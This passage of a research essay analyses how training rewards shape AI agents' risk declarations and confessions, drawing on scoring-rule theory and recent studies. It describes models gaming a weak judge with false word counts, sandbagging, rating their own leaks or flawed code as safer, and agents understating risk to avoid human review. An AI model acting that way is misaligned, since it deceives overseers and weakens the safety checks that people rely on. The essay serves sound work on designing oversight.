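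The confidence score alone would be a poor reward, because a model can earn the maximum score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. On hard questions, it could score higher by answering worse. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers and give it twice the weight of the confidence score.

With this reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7B model reached 94% accuracy and passed the threshold on 98% of questions. However, Che and colleagues used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test confidence that the model states in words, which is what most agents would have to provide.

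### How GRPO erases the size of a penalty

Even without a collapse, training may not respond to the penalty the designer chose. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

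Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 1, the wrong answers get an advantage of −0.58 and the abstentions get +1.73. With λ = 9, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation of the rewards grows in proportion to the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the penalty makes no difference in any group with exactly two different rewards. It affects the advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, which were rare in the paper's training runs. Groups in which every response earns the same reward have no effect on training.

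Che and colleagues work out the consequence for a model that rarely answers. A group then contains at most one answer, and its advantage has the same size whether it is right or wrong. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 4.5 it learns to answer questions that it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though the reward makes those answers a loss. They confirmed the effect for λ = 1, 4 and 9 by training a small decision component on top of the 1.5B model. (Division by the standard deviation can't explain the collapse described above, because they trained the full models with a method that doesn't use it.)

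The same arithmetic applies to risk declarations if all the responses in a group concern the same action and have the same outcome. When harm follows, LOW earns the miss penalty and HIGH earns zero. When no harm follows, HIGH earns the false-alarm penalty and LOW earns zero. Each group has only two possible rewards, so the division gives both penalties the same weight, even if the miss penalty is 20 and the false-alarm penalty is 0.01. A designer who sets the miss penalty at 20 and the false-alarm penalty at 1 would therefore train the model to declare HIGH when the risk exceeds 50%, instead of the 4.8% those penalties imply.

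A one-sided penalty keeps its direction, however, because groups without harm contain only zero rewards and have no effect, while every group with harm pushes toward HIGH. GRPO could therefore cancel the caution a designer intended with a lopsided penalty, yet still produce blanket over-declaration under a one-sided penalty. Task rewards would complicate this, since they add other values to each group.

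### RLEC

He and colleagues wanted a single model that answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a target *p*, which the user states in the prompt. An earlier attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), stated both the target and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), in the prompt. At a target of 80%, a wrong answer lost 4 points. He and colleagues report that the trained model made about the same share of errors at every target, and they got the same result when they repeated the training.

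The paper's own method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), still subtracts the group average but no longer divides by the standard deviation. This preserves the size of the penalty, but it also lets prompts with high targets dominate the training, because a wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 90% and would lose 99 at 99%. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks all the rewards for high targets, using the same factor for each outcome. At a target of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9, while the threshold stays at 90% throughout.

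With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and on about 49% at a target of 90%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. When it had to answer every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after standard training, so the new training barely affected its ability.

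A 30-billion-parameter model came closer to its targets. Across all test questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the average shortfall was 37 points, almost the same as with standard training. The model had learned to respond to the penalty, but it was still overconfident on obscure facts.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught a model to follow a stated cost ratio by showing it examples of worked calculations. RLEC achieves a similar result with rewards alone. It also lets the model abstain during training without the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, possibly because many of its training prompts have low targets, where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

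### From abstaining to declaring risk

The collapse would matter most for risk declarations under a lopsided penalty. For the 1,000 actions in the previous section, with a miss penalty of 20 and a false-alarm penalty of 0.1, declaring everything LOW has an expected penalty of 170 points, and declaring everything HIGH has one of 99. The best rule declares edits and deletions HIGH and directory listings LOW, and has an expected penalty of 27. If the mechanism carries over, a model that starts out declaring LOW could go past the best rule and end up declaring everything HIGH.

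If each false alarm has a penalty of 1, declaring everything HIGH has an expected penalty of 992, so early training would push the model toward LOW. It might then mislabel the few dangerous deletions instead of the many harmless listings.

When only under-declaration is penalised, over-declaring the risk of every action scores best, so a model can move toward that policy even without shared parameters or a faulty anchor. Training could still take a long time to get there. A directory listing with a true risk of 0.1% does no harm 999 times out of 1,000, and each of those times a high declaration and a low one both earn zero. The model's declaration for listings would then depend mostly on how it generalises from riskier actions, and partly on chance.

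Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that chance can strongly affect a behaviour the reward ignores. They trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Before this training, the model had learned to admit when its solution had failed. Afterward, it admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures, depending on the run, while it solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affected only rounding, made the admission rate vary between 19% and 85%.

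Feng and colleagues found the same instability with a meaningless opening phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, it appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of the 20 runs still followed the marker perfectly at the end of training. If an agent is neither penalized nor rewarded for what it declares about harmless actions, two copies with the same training could therefore differ widely in how often they raise false alarms.

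The comparison with abstaining has limits. A model that abstains doesn't answer, but an agent that declares HIGH may still carry out the action and earn the reward for the task. A grader can check a factual answer at once, whereas harm may appear weeks later, or never if the gate blocked the action. Che and colleagues also tested only one family of models and a choice between two symbols at a fixed position, not refusals in free text. A risk field with a few permitted levels, like the one in OpenHands, is closer to their set-up than a free-text refusal is.

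### Confessions

Several groups train models to report on their own behaviour after the fact. Unlike a risk declaration, such a report covers conduct that has already happened, so the model has much of the evidence. But it raises a similar question about incentives, since a model might learn to admit too much.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a *confession*, after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

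In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it did so in half the cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

OpenAI treats false confessions as a separate category but gives no rate for them in its text. It attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up tests in which, when the model had not misbehaved, its report usually said so or didn't mention the behaviour. This was already true before confession training, which changed it little.

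Whether confessing to everything would pay depends on the judge. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either confesses or denies a violation and earns a point if the judge accepts its report. Let *a* be how much more often the judge accepts a true confession than a false denial, and *b* how much more often it accepts a true denial than a false confession. Confessing then has the higher expected reward when the model's probability of having broken the rule exceeds

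*b* / (*a* + *b*).

This has the same form as the threshold for a HIGH flag. If the judge accepts false confessions as readily as true denials, *b* is zero and the model loses nothing by confessing every time. Barak and colleagues argue that a specific admission is easy to check, while confirming that an answer has no faults is hard. If so, the judge will reject many false confessions but miss many false denials, and the threshold will be above 50%. The judge protects less against vague false confessions, such as admitting to a slightly wrong tone, because they are hard to refute.

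Some evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment in which a model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words. A weak judge that counted badly scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count. Yet its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues add that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

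Training made admissions more frequent in most of Barak and colleagues' tests but less frequent in one on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid some consequence. In that test, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying why. Other kinds of report training produce many false reports. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained models to describe habits that researchers had hidden in them. With one method, 59% of the responses were hallucinated, and a better method reduced this to 29%.

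### Models that rate their own actions as safer

Before any penalty is applied, language models tend to understate the risk of what they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions in two contexts. In one, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared in the model's own turn, either earlier in the same response or in a previous one.

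Models rated actions as safer and more correct when the conversation presented the actions as their own. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code with planted security flaws when it was presented as their own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 in the conversation that presented the leak as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

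The bias also makes ratings less informative. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rating code in a new conversation scored a working piece above a faulty one 99% of the time. When the model had written the code in the same response, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because it rated its faulty code too highly. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help. Telling it in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself.

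OpenHands asks for the risk level in the same output as the command, which resembles the condition with the 89% figure. A penalty for misses would therefore at first correct a real bias toward under-declaration, and a moderate penalty might bring declarations closer to the true risk. Designers may not notice this bias if they test the agent on another model's actions, because the bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models rated code they had not written. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

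### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An agent can also recognise a danger in general but overlook it in a particular case. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* tested this in models mostly from 2024, using 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated environments. Each model first read a short summary of a case, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and had to say whether this was risky. It then judged the full record of the same case. Finally, it took over as the agent just before the risky step.

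| Test | Share of cases passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Recognising the risk in a summary | more than 98% |
| Recognising the risk in the full record | 60% to 88% |
| Acting safely | 5% to 26% |

Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed them all. The tests themselves therefore penalized only missed risks, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how often the models would have raised false alarms about safe actions. The lower figure for full records is more informative, because the models missed between 12% and 40% of the risks even though "risky" was always the correct answer.

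The last test shows that recognising a risk does not reliably stop an agent from taking it. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was not clearly smaller in more capable models. Agents acted safely more often when the same model separately reviewed a summary of each proposed action and could send it back. With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 80% of cases, up from 18%, compared with 55% when it only received safety instructions.

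## Scores under which the honest report pays best

A designer can penalize misses far more heavily than false alarms and still give the agent no reason to misstate a risk. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, under which an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. A rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper but not strictly proper, so an agent loses nothing under it by calling every action dangerous.

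### Brier's squared penalty

The best-known proper score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could "play the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a declared risk *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if harm follows and *r*² if it doesn't. An agent that believes the risk is *p* has an expected penalty of

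*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* = *p*, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. (Brier's original version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score.)

As the earlier example of squared penalties showed, if a designer multiplies only the miss penalty, the honest report no longer gets the best expected score. A designer who raises the miss penalty therefore has to reshape the false-alarm penalty to match.

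There is a general recipe for penalties that make the honest report the best one. It comes from a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) credit to McCarthy and Savage and prove rigorously in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They state it for rewards, and reversing the sign gives the version for penalties. It starts with a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends downward everywhere, like a hill. The penalties for a report *r* come from the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. The line's height at 1 is the penalty if harm follows, and its height at 0 is the penalty if no harm follows.

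An agent that believes the risk is *p* expects a penalty equal to the line's height at *p*. Every such line lies above the hill except where it touches, so the agent does best by reporting *p*, which selects the line that touches there. For the Brier score, the hill is *p*(1 − *p*), which is symmetrical and peaks at 50%, but a lopsided hill works equally well as long as it bends downward throughout. The converse also holds, apart from some technical conditions: every strictly proper score comes from such a hill.

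### A sum of yes-or-no decisions

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, found another way to build these scores, which is easier to connect to a gate. Suppose a reader treats an action as dangerous whenever its declared risk exceeds a cut-off *t*, and the agent's penalty is *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss. The formula for a flag, *f*/(*f* + *m*), then equals *t*, so the agent wants the action flagged when its true risk is above *t*. It can achieve this by reporting the true risk.

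A score can add up the penalties for many cut-offs, with whatever weight seems appropriate for each. An honest report leads to the best decision at every cut-off, so it also has the lowest expected total penalty. Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. Such a score is strictly proper if every interval of cut-offs has positive weight.

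Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write the sum as two integrals, where *w*(*t*) is the weight on cut-off *t*:

- If harm follows, the penalty is the integral of (1 − *t*)*w*(*t*) from *r* to 1, because the report was too low for every cut-off above *r*.
- If no harm follows, the penalty is the integral of *t* *w*(*t*) from 0 to *r*, because the report raised a false alarm at every cut-off below *r*.

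Equal weights give the Brier score, apart from a factor of two. Weights of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grow without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1, give the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln *r* if harm follows and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) uses Schervish's result to explain how to choose the weights. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet. Before knowing which decision will come up, that person can value an accurate estimate by averaging its usefulness across all of them. The right score therefore depends on the decisions people expect to base on the estimate. For example, if an operator reviews any action with a risk above 1%, cut-offs near 1% should get much of the weight.

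A score with nearly all its weight around one cut-off, however, gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate far from that cut-off. In an example from Merkle and Steyvers, the weight is concentrated around 25%, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets almost the same result as one who always says 85%. The score is still strictly proper in the mathematical sense, but Merkle and Steyvers call it "practically non-strict". An agent scored this way would have little reason to distinguish a dangerous action from a very dangerous one.

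The weights can also change which forecaster looks best. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. One ranked third under Brier's score but last under the logarithmic score, because some of that person's very confident forecasts had turned out wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, although both scores encourage honest reports. With so few forecasters, this is only a rough guide to how much the choice of score matters elsewhere.

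### Heavier penalties for misses

Statisticians have designed asymmetric proper scores for decades. Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) pointed out that the scores in practical use were all symmetric and developed a family of asymmetric ones, including a quadratic score for the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts. The aim was to compare forecasters fairly, not to penalize misses more heavily. Under Brier's score, an unskilled forecaster in a desert can do well by always giving a 1% chance of rain, and an asymmetric score can account for that.

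The same freedom lets a designer punish misses more. Let the penalty be

−ln *r* − (1 − *r*) if harm follows, and *r* if it doesn't.

The expected penalty simplifies to *r* − *p* ln *r* − *p*. Its slope is 1 − *p*/*r*, which is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when *r* is above *p*, so the expected penalty is lowest at *r* = *p*. In Schervish's terms, a cut-off *t* has weight 1/*t*, so a cut-off of 1% has ten times the weight of a cut-off of 10%.

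The table shows what an agent pays for various reports, and what it expects to pay if it believes the risk is 5%.

| Declared risk | Penalty if harm follows | Penalty if no harm follows | Expected penalty at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.91 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 3.62 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 0.05 | **0.15** |
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

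The penalty for a miss grows without limit as the declared risk approaches zero, while the penalty for a false alarm never exceeds 1. Even so, when the true risk is 5%, an agent that declares 100% has an expected penalty more than six times that of an honest agent, because it incurs the false-alarm penalty 95 times in 100.

### A proper score for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH

Many agents declare a level instead of a number, and a designer can score levels by the same method. Suppose LOW means a risk below 1%, MEDIUM a risk from 1% to 10%, and HIGH a risk above 10%. At the 1% cut-off, the penalty is 0.99 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm. At the 10% cut-off, the penalties are 0.90 and 0.10. A LOW declaration followed by harm is a miss at both cut-offs, so its total penalty is 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89. A HIGH declaration without harm is a false alarm at both, so its total penalty is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11.

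| Level | Charge if harm follows | Charge if no harm follows | Expected charge at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 1.89 | 0 | 0.0945 |
| MEDIUM | 0.90 | 0.01 | **0.0545** |
| HIGH | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1045 |

At a risk of 5%, MEDIUM correctly has the lowest expected penalty. LOW and MEDIUM have equal expected penalties at exactly 1%, and MEDIUM and HIGH at exactly 10%, so the agent's best report changes at the defined boundaries between levels.

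Without the charges in the third column, the penalty becomes one-sided. HIGH then carries no charge, while the expected charge is 0.045 for MEDIUM and 0.0945 for LOW, so the agent should declare HIGH, as it should at any other risk above zero. The charges that prevent this are small, the largest being about a seventeenth of the charge for harm after a LOW declaration.

The charges add up over many harmless actions. For the earlier set of 900 directory listings, 80 file edits and 20 deletions, an agent that declares the correct level for each action has an expected total charge of 5.5. The total rises to 16 if the agent declares everything LOW and to 109 if it declares everything HIGH.

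A designer who cares more about one cut-off can multiply both of its penalties by the same number. For example, raising the penalties at the 10% cut-off from 0.9 and 0.1 to 9 and 1 gives the agent ten times as much incentive to get that decision right and leaves the cut-off at 10%.

### When the incentive is weak

An honest report has the best expected score under these rules, but a slightly dishonest one does nearly as well. Under Brier's score, the extra expected penalty is (*r* − *p*)², so for a risk of 5%, declaring 10% adds only 0.0025 points, while declaring 100% adds 0.9. Under the lopsided score above, the same exaggeration to 10% adds 0.015. With levels, declaring HIGH rather than MEDIUM for an action with a 9% risk adds 0.01. A modest outside stake, such as a delay at the gate, could outweigh any of these small differences.

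When harms are rare, it takes many actions for honest reporting to score better reliably. Suppose a kind of action has a true risk of 1%. One agent declares 1% each time, another declares 0.1%, and the lopsided score applies to both. Over 100 such actions, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs, in which case the agent that understated the risk has the better total. Over 1,000 actions, its chance of having the better total falls to about 1%. If the true risk were 0.1% and the second agent declared 0.01%, it would take roughly 10,000 actions to compare them as reliably.

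During training, a strictly proper score, unlike a one-sided penalty, teaches the model something from every harmless action, because a lower declared risk always scores better when no harm occurs. Only the rare harmful cases push declarations back up, so a model that never encounters one for a certain kind of action will learn to declare almost no risk for it.

The guarantee also requires that the reporter care only about the average score. Suppose a person receives a dollar minus the squared error and values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. If this person believes the risk is 5%, the best report is about 10.5%, because a higher report narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Such caution pulls reports toward 50%, so people overstate small risks and understate large ones.

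*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that one must know everything that shapes an agent's attitude to uncertainty before using a proper score to learn its belief. An alternative for people is to pay them in lottery tickets. Each point then raises the chance of winning a fixed prize, so a person who wants the prize should maximise expected points. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that this works with a squared score. Reinforcement learning normally aims to maximise average reward, so it doesn't by itself make a model cautious about uncertainty. However, the varied escalation thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured suggest that a model may retain some caution from earlier training.

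### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader decide which actions to review. If 0.85% of its actions do harm, it can declare a risk of 0.85% every time, and its stated probability will match the observed frequency. Declarations are useful only if they also have *discrimination*, meaning that they are higher for the actions that do harm than for those that don't.

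The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these qualities in Brier's score. The average score equals *reliability* minus *resolution* plus *uncertainty*. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of harm among the actions that received it, so a lower value means better calibration. Resolution measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall rate of harm. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate, so the agent's reports can't change it.

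The table gives the expected total penalties for the 1,000 listings, edits and deletions, using the single-number version of Brier's score. The agent in the third row overstates every risk but keeps the risks in the right order, which is roughly what squared penalties of 20 and 1 would encourage.

| What the agent declares | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Total penalty |
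|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks: 0.1%, 2%, 30% | 0 | 1.76 | 8.43 | 6.67 |
| Always 0.85% | 0 | 0 | 8.43 | 8.43 |
| Inflated risks: 2%, 29%, 90% | 13.36 | 1.76 | 8.43 | 20.02 |
| Always 100% | 983.07 | 0 | 8.43 | 991.50 |

An agent that always declares a risk of 0.85% gets a better total score than one that inflates its risks. But the inflated declarations are far more informative, because they still separate deletions from listings as well as the true risks do, while the constant declaration gives every action the same risk. Audits of declared risks should therefore measure calibration and discrimination separately.

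In a series of 85 forecasts in Brier's paper, rain fell in about 7% of the cases where the stated chance was below 20%, but in only half of those where it was at least 80%. The forecasters overstated the chance of rain but could tell wet periods from dry ones. Brier also warned that forecasts aren't necessarily useful just because their stated probabilities match the observed ones, since usefulness depends on how often the forecasts are close to 0 or 100%.

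A strictly proper score gives an agent some reason to learn more than the overall rate, because better information lowers its expected penalty. The size of the reduction depends on the score's weights. In the example above, an agent that knows the true risks has a Brier penalty 21% lower than one that knows only the overall rate. Under the lopsided score, the penalty is 51% lower, falling from 40.5 points to 19.7, because that score gives more weight to the low cut-offs that separate listings from edits. For rare harms, a lopsided score can therefore reward an agent more for telling small risks apart, as well as reflect the operator's fear of misses.

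### RLCR

Several groups have trained language models on proper scores, mostly to score a model's confidence in its own answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0.

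A model scored only on its confidence can do well by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence, removes this incentive. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

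The proof does not carry over to every proper score. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose, as it would whenever its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with other proper scores if they are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

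A similar problem can arise when an agent chooses the action whose risk it declares. Under the lopsided score, an honest agent's expected penalty is −*p* ln *p*, which is zero both when harm is impossible and when it is certain. An agent that does certain harm and declares 100% therefore receives no penalty, so the designer also has to penalize the harm itself. With this score, an added penalty of at least 1 for each harm makes the expected total penalty rise with the risk at every level.

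Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for correct answers only.

They measured calibration by the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. They measured discrimination by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

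| | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other tests, average** | | |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The result also goes beyond the experiments by Che and colleagues because the model states its confidence in words, which they did not test.

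Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the comparison model to add such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The average gap of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. On these tests, the RLCR model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. An agent that declared risk accurately on its training tasks could likewise misjudge a new kind of action.

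### Training on confidence levels

A risk field usually allows only a few values. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Brier's score to this situation. It averages the squared error of each permitted confidence value, from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability that the model gives that value. By the identity in Brier's proof, this average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the permitted value closest to its true chance of being right.

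Training on HotpotQA reduced calibration error on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model of the same size. A Qwen model improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42, so a limited amount of training with a proper score does not ensure good calibration.

Li and colleagues also asked models trained on percentages to state their confidence as high, medium or low. These models separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives tested, though slightly less well than when they used percentages. Li and colleagues couldn't test calibration in this format because the three words had no defined probabilities. The cut-offs of 1% and 10% in the worked example would define those probabilities for risk levels.

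### Five proper scores compared

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, the honest one, but training never reaches it exactly, so the choice of score might still affect what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five of these scores. The model read news summaries and gave the probability of a future event, such as a tariff suspension or an election victory. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965, and the events occurred in 28.5% of the test questions.

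Two scores from the beta family were used in addition to the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. This family lets a designer choose which cut-offs get the most weight. Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight around 50%, while Beta(2,8) puts most of it on low cut-offs, so its largest penalty for a miss is four times its largest penalty for a false alarm.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
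|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, always answering 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Every model trained on these scores improved on the original, mostly in calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, improved only a little.

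Beta(2,8) is the closest test so far of whether a lopsided proper score leads a language model to exaggerate, and in this experiment it didn't. With this reward, the model had the second-lowest calibration error and, according to a statistical analysis of the errors, the largest reduction in systematic bias. Beta(8,8) had the worst calibration. That fits Merkle and Steyvers' warning about nearly flat scores, since changing a report that is already far from 50% has little effect on the Beta(8,8) penalty.

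Each result in the table comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times. On average, the log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score than the Brier-trained models (0.165 against 0.166) and the same AUROC. Their average calibration error was still lower, at 0.043 against 0.066. In the error analysis, the Brier-trained models again used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models' forecasts varied less at random.

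To keep the rewards proper during training, Turtel and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. He and colleagues found that this division could erase the size of a penalty. Turtel and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for departing from the original model, because it would have made the model trade accuracy against staying close to its old answers. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar problem in evaluation, where forecasters often convert scores into *skill scores*, which measure improvement over a baseline. This conversion generally makes a proper score improper. Murphy showed that for Brier's score the resulting gain from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

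Turtel and colleagues limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid infinite penalties. This limit would matter more for agents than for news forecasts, because an agent could not report a one-in-a-million risk as any lower than a one-in-a-thousand risk. An agent that takes millions of actions would need a lower floor, which would raise the maximum penalty for a miss.

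## When the declaration decides whether the agent may act

The argument for blanket over-declaration assumes that declarations affect the agent only through their score. This is rarely true when the declaration decides whether the agent may act. A high declaration leads to a wait, a review or a refusal, and an agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks may lose some of that reward each time. This gives the agent a reason to declare less risk than it believes there is.

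Such a stake can help under a one-sided penalty because it works like a penalty for false alarms. If the agent in the earlier example loses 20 points for a miss and values acting without review at 0.1 points, it declares directory listings LOW and file edits and deletions HIGH, as it did with a false-alarm penalty of 0.1.

Under a proper score, the honest report is already the best one, so the same stake distorts it.

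### A worked example

Suppose a gate sends every action with a declared risk above 10% to a reviewer, and the agent receives a Brier (squared-error) penalty on its declarations, with a weight of 1. If an action's true risk is 20% and the agent declares 20%, the action waits for review. If the agent declares exactly 10%, the action runs at once, and the expected penalty rises by (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01. The agent therefore under-declares if acting without review is worth more than 0.01 points to it. If a finished task earns one point, the agent under-declares when skipping review raises its chance of finishing by more than one percentage point.

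The more an agent gains by acting unreviewed, the larger the risks it will understate. If acting unreviewed is worth *b* points, the agent declares the 10% limit for every action with a true risk between 10% and 10% + √*b*, and the reviewer sees none of these actions. The range extends to 30% when *b* is 0.04 and to 60% when *b* is 0.25. Giving the score more weight narrows the range but never eliminates it, because understating a risk just above the limit adds very little to the penalty. For example, declaring 10% for a risk of 11% adds only 0.0001 points.

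How much risk the agent will under-declare also depends on the scoring rule. Under Brier's score, the added penalty for under-declaring is the square of the gap between the true risk and the limit. Under the previous section's score for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, which has a cut-off at 10%, it is the gap itself. Declaring MEDIUM for a 20% risk therefore adds 0.10 points, ten times as much as under Brier's score. With a stake of 0.04, the agent would under-declare risks only up to 14%, compared with 30% under Brier's score.

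### Why a reward for autonomy breaks a proper score

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this conflict in general. In their model, an agent states its confidence *r* that an action will succeed, and the true probability of success is *p*. If failure counts as harm, a confidence of 80% is a declared risk of 20%. What they call inflated confidence is therefore under-declared risk. The agent's payoff is

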